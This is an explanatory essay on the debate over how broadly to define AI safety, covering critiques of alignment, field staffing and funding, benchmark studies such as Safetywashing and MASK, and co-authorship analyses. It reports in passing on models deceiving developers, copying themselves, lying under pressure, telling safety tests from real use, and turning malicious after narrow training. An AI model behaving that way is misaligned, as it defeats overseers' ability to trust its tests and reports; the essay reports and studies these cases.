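A common reply to systemic criticism is that engineers can't do much with it. An engineer can train a model to refuse a request and measure how often it does, but "reform the incentives" is too large a task for one person or one quarter. Kroll and colleagues concede that technical fixes persist partly because they are easier to measure, and warn that nobody can install a safety culture like an operating system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* identifies a related gap, which is that people who manage AI risk have no shared framework for deciding whether to intervene in the data, the model, the application or the law.

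Some of the critics' proposals are specific, and lawmakers could turn them into rules without knowing how a neural network works. Data & Society (2024) recommended that organisations stop using AI that has not been shown to work in the real world, that governments ban it in areas such as criminal justice and decisions about public benefits, and that people be able to appeal to a human when it fails.

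Critics have also suggested changes to training. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes a method in which people experience the simulated consequences of a model's advice before they rate it. The method is technical, but it came from asking what happens after a conversation ends. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a camera works underwater. The customer, pleased, rates the answer highly. If the customer first learns that the camera broke underwater, the rating will be lower, and training will do less to reward the model for saying what people want to hear.

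An organisation can make a general commitment measurable. For example, companies that run large online services set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. If a company promises that its service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Kroll and colleagues think this works because managers agree to the limit before they have a particular launch to defend.

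An AI company could set a similar budget for serious incidents and stop releasing products when the budget ran out. But this assumes that some failure is acceptable and that the company can learn from it. Such a budget would suit incidents like harmful medical advice or leaked data better than a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

### Whether alignment shields developers

Some critics believe that the focus on alignment also helps companies avoid blame, because people discussing how to restrain a dangerous machine stop asking about the company that built it. The writer in The Conversation said that the idea of alignment casts AI companies as "guardians protecting users from rogue AI" when they may themselves be causing harm. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, makes the charge about AGI more generally, saying that the movement to build it uses the language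 of safety "to evade accountability".

A company's claim that its models are aligned can also take the place of outside checks. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because the company said its training method aligned the models with human values. They add that nobody had independently evaluated this claim.

Singhal makes the most detailed argument, based on the wording of company policies and laws. OpenAI's policy treats a model's ability to copy itself as a concern whether the model was told to or acted on its own initiative, so the definition leaves out any person who gave the order. California's law on advanced AI treats certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer as a critical safety incident. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but the classification doesn't depend on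 who instructed the model or connected it to other software.

Singhal thinks both documents wrongly treat the model as solely responsible for its failures. The model's judgement came from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers, drafted its guiding principles and set the limits for its tests. When a company says that a model "went rogue", it is describing a situation that these people failed to foresee. Singhal's term for the belief that a system is safe because developers have given its most visible part a conscience is the "conscience fallacy".

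He also argues that most of what companies call safety is security. A security team enforces a policy that its owner wrote, whereas safety requires society to find the remaining risk tolerable. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but a country is safe from guns only if its laws, training and customs keep people from shooting one another. A company that sets the limits for its own model and judges whether the model has stayed within them can show at most that the model is secure.

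The last point is convincing, but it is less clear that the wording protects anybody. A building inspector who writes that a boiler exploded has not excused the manufacturer. California's law requires developers to report incidents and penalises those who don't, so a report about a deceptive model still comes from an identifiable company. Singhal himself says that the model absorbs the blame "in explanation if not in law". The law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, but legislators could close that gap without changing how anyone describes a model.

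One of Singhal's own examples also supports research on the model itself. After researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure code, it produced malicious advice on unrelated subjects and statements that AI should enslave humans. Singhal uses this to argue for rules about training data. But the people who wrote the code had not expressed a view about slavery, and training on it had an effect they never intended. Investigators need to know both who chose the data and why the model responded to it in this way.

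Singhal proposes that incident reports state who made the relevant decisions. Companies that keep their methods secret would have to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm, while those that registered their methods with a public authority would be assessed against a recognised standard. Placing the burden of proof on secretive companies would give them a strong reason to be open, but it could be unfair, because it may be impossible to prove that a widely used model had no part in a particular harm.

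Alignment researchers are often harsh critics of AI companies. MIRI wants to stop the companies' most advanced work, and the 2023 overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recommended legal liability and outside audits. Companies may use the language of alignment to look responsible, but that doesn't mean alignment research makes them less accountable.

### What 383 papers can show

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to settle part of the argument in *AI Safety for Everyone* by examining the research. They worried that linking AI safety closely to extinction would exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field and create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe in the risk.

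Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers. One of these was a machine ethics dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, so Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh evidently counted machine ethics as part of safety. The searches, which ended on 1 November 2023, produced 2,783 papers. They removed those that were not mainly about AI, did not express a need for safe AI or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 by the risk each addressed, listed here from the most common to the least.

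| Type of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels or corrupted data mislead a model |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can see how a system reached its decision |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system is for |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries something dangerous while learning |
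| Adversarial attacks | An attacker alters the inputs or the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

The few papers directly about existential risk were in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues the older tradition of making technology safe, and that people should not equate it with preventing extinction.

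The review's search made a broad result likely. Statisticians and engineers use "robust" for any method that copes with bad data, so it is not surprising that noise and outliers came first. Some of those researchers may never have described their work as AI safety. As its authors acknowledge, the review also left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Silva put ordinary reliability research in a separate category and found that interpretability was the largest subject. Neither count is wrong, but each depends on how its authors defined safety.

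The review shows that many people work on making AI safe without thinking about extinction. That is a good reason for a conference or a funder not to require a belief in existential risk. But the review doesn't show how a field should divide its effort. Suppose researchers have written 100 papers on noisy data and five on AI systems that deceive their operators. Five might be too many if such deception is unlikely or impossible to study, or far too few if it is dangerous and neglected. To decide, a funder would have to estimate the size of each risk and how much another paper would reduce it.

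Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't claim to have answered that question, and they say they don't want to diminish the importance of existential risk. Their worries about exclusion and resistance are plausible, and the makers of the 2022 course shared the worry about exclusion. But a review of papers can't test either worry. That would require asking researchers who avoided the field why they did, or comparing how people respond to different descriptions of it.

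### The same measures for different reasons

Many safety researchers reply that they and their critics want much the same things. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds "significant overlap" in the outcomes the two groups hope for, despite their past conflicts. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting between the two groups that Lazar helped organise at Stanford in November 2023. Official bodies also began to use the critics' language. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) quotes the US standards agency calling AI systems "inherently socio-technical", and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which Nelson considered too narrow, calling for "sociotechnical infrastructure".

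There may also be a political reason to cooperate. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that people worried about extinction used to fear that jobs and surveillance would push their concern out of legislation. It suggests that these more familiar worries could get legislators to take extinction seriously. AI ethics researchers might reasonably dislike this plan, since it treats the harms they study as a way to interest people in something else.

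The critics also disagree about how much attention long-term risks deserve. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes them seriously but wants accountability for existing uses of AI to come first, as Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Lazar and Nelson want to study present and future dangers together. Gebru and Torres see the focus on extinction as part of the problem, and Kroll and colleagues refuse to discuss risk in those terms. A safety researcher could easily work with AlgorithmWatch or with Lazar and Nelson, but would find it much harder to satisfy the others without giving up work on long-term risks.

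People who agree on a measure may still want different versions of it. Nearly everyone in this debate, for example, supports independent audits. An auditor checking whether a bank's model discriminates needs records of its decisions about real customers, while one checking whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon needs biologists and access to the model before its release. A regulator that can afford only one of these audits still has to decide which danger matters more.

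## What the widening did to the field

Critics of the wider field who put alignment first expected technical work to lose people and money to policy. Others expected ordinary progress in AI to be mistaken for progress in safety, or warnings about extinction to crowd out concern about present harms. Researchers can now partly check all of these predictions against data, though most of the data describe the field without showing why it changed.

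### How many people do technical work

Nobody keeps an official register of people who work on AI safety. The most useful count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, appeared on the online forum LessWrong and updates the same analyst's 2022 estimate. It uses full-time equivalents, so two half-time jobs count as one.

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
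| Policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 |
| Technical share of the total | 75% | 55% |

Technical work didn't shrink. It doubled in three years, but non-technical work grew fivefold.

The fivefold figure is probably too high, because the analyst's newer list is more complete. Trend lines the analyst fitted to the 2025 list alone show technical staff growing by 21 per cent a year and non-technical staff by roughly 30 per cent. Projecting those rates back three years gives about 340 technical and 230 non-technical staff in 2022. On those figures, the technical share fell only from 60 to 55 per cent.

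The trend lines are also distorted, because the analyst assumed that every organisation had its present staff from its first year. For example, the analyst counts Google DeepMind as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it had only just opened. This overstates the field's past size and understates its growth. The present figures are partly guesses too, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Readers found one organisation listed twice and thought the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. One suspected that the 2025 total missed between a third and a half of the field. Errors of this size could change the technical share considerably, but they probably don't hide a decline in technical work.

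The "technical" category is also too broad for people who hold the alignment-first view. Its largest groups work on language models, interpretability and a mixture of subjects such as robustness. Wentworth's Bob, who picked an easy problem and kept his funding, counts the same as someone trying to work out how to direct a superintelligence. Technical safety may also have grown more slowly than the companies it is meant to make safe. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and guessed that the number of people making AI more capable was rising by 30 to 40 per cent a year.

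Even perfect staff counts would not show whether the widening helped or harmed technical research, because nobody knows how many technical researchers a narrower field would have had. Suppose that 150 of the 500 non-technical staff would have done technical work in a narrower field, and that policy campaigns attracted 80 technical researchers who would not otherwise have joined. The widening would then have left the field with 70 fewer technical researchers. If the two numbers were swapped, it would have added 70. The counts would be the same in both cases, at 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff.

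Other events make the cause still harder to identify. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and drew attention to every part of the field, and non-technical work began to grow faster around 2023. MIRI turned to politics because it had lost hope of solving alignment in time. A shift like that raises the non-technical share even if nobody has accepted a wider definition of safety. Interviews with people in policy jobs could at least show how many of them had left technical work for those jobs.

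### Where the money went

Funding has grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), it reported committing $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and said it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Fieldbuilding means training, events and other ways of bringing people in, so these totals don't show how much went to alignment.

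Several of the largest grants, however, went to technical researchers. The foundation gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to a new organisation called Resolution for alignment research. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to interest other leading mathematicians in AI safety.

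Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers a dozen other funders. Its table adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. It counts some money twice, because one fund passes it to another, and many of the figures are guesses or targets. The bulletin also doesn't separate technical work from governance. Still, Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so a change in its priorities could alter the whole field's balance.

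Governance has not obviously lost out either. The foundation Coefficient Giving said in its call for governance proposals, copied on Longterm Wiki, that it expected its giving in that area to keep growing in 2026.

With this much money available, funding a policy institute is less likely to mean denying a grant to an alignment team. Coefficient Giving wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time was the main limit on what it could achieve. So the two kinds of work may still compete for talented graduates and grantmakers' time, and they would compete for money again if donations fell.

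### When ordinary progress looks like safety

A funder spending this quickly has to distinguish safety research from research that only makes models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the field's standard tests, or benchmarks, could make that distinction. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper and contributed the idea. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety.

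They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is the same, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −100 per cent means the order is reversed.

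The table gives some of the results. A higher score on each test means a safer model.

| What the test is supposed to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI on difficult material | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
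| Fairness in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to get round refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The first four safety tests in the table were therefore no more distinct from capability than capability tests are from one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track capability. A company could improve its score on these by training a larger model, then announce that its models had become safer.

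They found a real case at Google DeepMind, which had listed one version of a bias test called BBQ among the safety results for its Gemma models. The test's designers had included that version only for comparison, and its correlation with capability was 76.8 per cent. Some earlier tests that Hendrycks had helped to create also did badly, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A, an image test whose results had a 97.9 per cent correlation with ordinary accuracy.

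Sometimes the problem is how researchers score a test. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, but one is always 90 per cent sure and the other always 60 per cent sure. A common measure called the Brier score, on which lower is better, includes the term c(1 − c), where c is the model's confidence. This term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the first seems better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure without the extra term.

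Ren and colleagues could easily separate most of the bias tests from capability, but not the tests of alignment or of supervising advanced AI, which are core technical subjects. These results don't suggest that ethics and social questions made the field vague. The team proposed a strict definition of safety for machine learning research, under which a goal counts as safety only if measurements can separate it from general capability. Hendrycks co-authored the proposal in the same year that he published a textbook with long chapters on governance and collective action. He seems to have wanted a field with many subjects and a high standard for its technical claims.

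The study is less convincing as a verdict on alignment research. Its alignment tests recorded which answers people or other models preferred, and a model could please every user while having aims of its own. Its supervision tests were sets of difficult questions that researchers use to find out whether a weak supervisor can get correct answers from a stronger model. The stronger model's score alone doesn't show this. So Ren and colleagues go beyond their data when they call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding ML safety research.

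### What later benchmarks found

Newer tests have tried to separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 87.3 per cent), but they still lied. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, likewise describes capability and safety as only partly correlated. Safety-specific training had reduced agents' vulnerability more than general progress would predict.

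But a test can be distinct from capability and still be a poor guide to safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four tests of agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each record is unsafe. About 52.7 per cent of the records are. A program that calls every record unsafe therefore finds all the unsafe ones and is right 52.7 per cent of the time. R-Judge's main score combines those two figures:

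Score = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five had some ability to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

The tests also ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and the worst at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge. It may have looked safe on the first test partly because, as a small model, it fails at complicated tasks of any kind. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) averages six tests of dangerous behaviour into a single Risk Index, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. An average makes models easy to compare but can hide disagreements like this one.

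Wang and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with the 2024 results. When they had tested only seven models, good results on one of those two tests seemed to go with bad results on the other (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their strongest correlations would probably hold with a different selection of models, but some of the weaker ones might change.

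Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 per cent tested only for dangers that their designers had defined in advance. They also found that 79 per cent relied mainly on pass rates, which don't measure how severe a failure is or how often it would happen in ordinary use. In their data, for example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones. People made hateful requests nearly three times as often, so the model would let through about six times as many hateful requests as self-harm requests.

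It is also unclear how much these tests influence anyone. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who develop safety benchmarks were often unsure whether others used their work as intended, or used it at all. Ren and colleagues had assumed that popular benchmarks help decide where effort and money go. Low use would reduce both the harm done by misleading benchmarks and the benefit of good ones.

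### Who writes papers with whom

Safety and ethics researchers should be publishing together more often if the wider field had brought them together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for such collaboration in 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 terms typical of either field, then used a language model to remove papers that were not about either. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 (9.5 per cent) both.

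Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined people from the same community. The share was 73.5 per cent for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics researcher.

These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety researchers, 36 joining two ethics researchers and 17 joining one of each. If each researcher had the same number of links but chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half the links would join members of the same community. So the two groups do seem to work mostly separately.

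But this calculation has no category for people who belong to both groups, who make up 51 per cent of the network by Roytburg and Miller's own count. It seems either to leave them out or to assign each of them to one side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two communities and make the divide look wider than it is.

Some of the separation also comes from the method itself. Roytburg and Miller used the same papers to label people and to link them to their co-authors. Two people who have written only with each other, and only about safety, will always count as a link within the safety community. Roytburg and Miller tested whether their results could be due to chance by shuffling the labels at random and repeating the calculations. Shuffling also breaks the connection between a person's label and their papers, so it can't correct for this problem.

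They describe the contact between the communities as fragile because it depends on so few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with many others, not from the division between safety and ethics.

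The network combines all six years, so it can't show whether the widening brought the communities closer. Co-authorship also misses other contact, such as reading and citing one another's work. The low share of papers that used both vocabularies is more direct evidence, and it agrees with Silva's count, in which few safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups.

The two communities also receive very different amounts of money. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports public-interest work on AI, reports in *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* that it received 325 proposals and distributed €2.4 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed more than 100 times as much to its safety work that year. This compares a small European fund with the largest safety donor, and ethics researchers have other sources of money, such as universities. The gap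 also doesn't show that safety took money from ethics, since a donor who fears extinction might never have paid for work on migration or consumer rights.

### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

Critics such as Gebru and Torres say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

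People who read the headlines about extinction rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe higher than people who read nothing did, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not become consistently less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, their rating of AI's ability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points, and in the third, every group considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

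One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. When they repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants, they found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction. The drop in the second experiment may therefore have been due to chance.

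This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It doesn't show what happens after years of such coverage, and the participants came from a paid survey site. More importantly, newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so one concern could crowd out another there even if individuals care about both. To test for this, or for a link with the cuts to trust and safety teams that worried Lazar and Nelson, researchers would have to study budgets, news coverage and laws instead of opinions.

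### Which institutions took up the wider definition

Governments and funders have adopted parts of the wider definition. The latest International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was published on 3 February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it covers misuse, structural risks and societal risks, along with ways to manage risk and make society more resilient. It also covers technical problems, and Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, highlights its warning that models have learned to tell safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. The experts treated policy recommendations as outside their task.

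Roytburg and Miller complained that the 2025 edition largely neglected bias and fairness. The edition's contributors still included people from several sides of the debate, such as Hendrycks's co-author Mazeika, the critics Narayanan and Kapoor, and Nelson.

New funders have also chosen broad remits. Manifund reports that the "AI resilience" programme of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, covers biological and cyber threats, model safety and AI's effects on young people. A German fund that opened in September 2026 supports work on loss of control, but also on concentrated power, international agreements and AI's gradual effects on social behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies, whereas most benchmarks score only their models.

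Hendrycks's textbook probably had little to do with any of this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described structural risk in 2019, and the British government, which commissioned the international report, was already organising international talks on AI safety in 2023, before the textbook came out in 2024. The book's influence is easier to see in teaching. The Center for AI Safety runs a free course based on it, but because this is Hendrycks's own organisation, the course is weak evidence that other teachers have adopted the book. Training in AI safety has also grown for other reasons. BlueDot Impact, which began training people in 2022, has raised $71 million, according to Manifund, and went from 6 to 20 staff in six months.

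While funders were broadening their aims, the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a similar emphasis on national security, along with support for American companies. Both were political decisions meant to stress security and economic growth, and there is little sign that the dispute among researchers influenced them.

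The changes hurt the ethics side of the field more than alignment. Britain's institute said it would not focus on bias, but it runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million with contributions from charities and AI companies. The American centre works with two government research agencies on a programme that pays universities to study interpretability, robustness and the control of AI systems.
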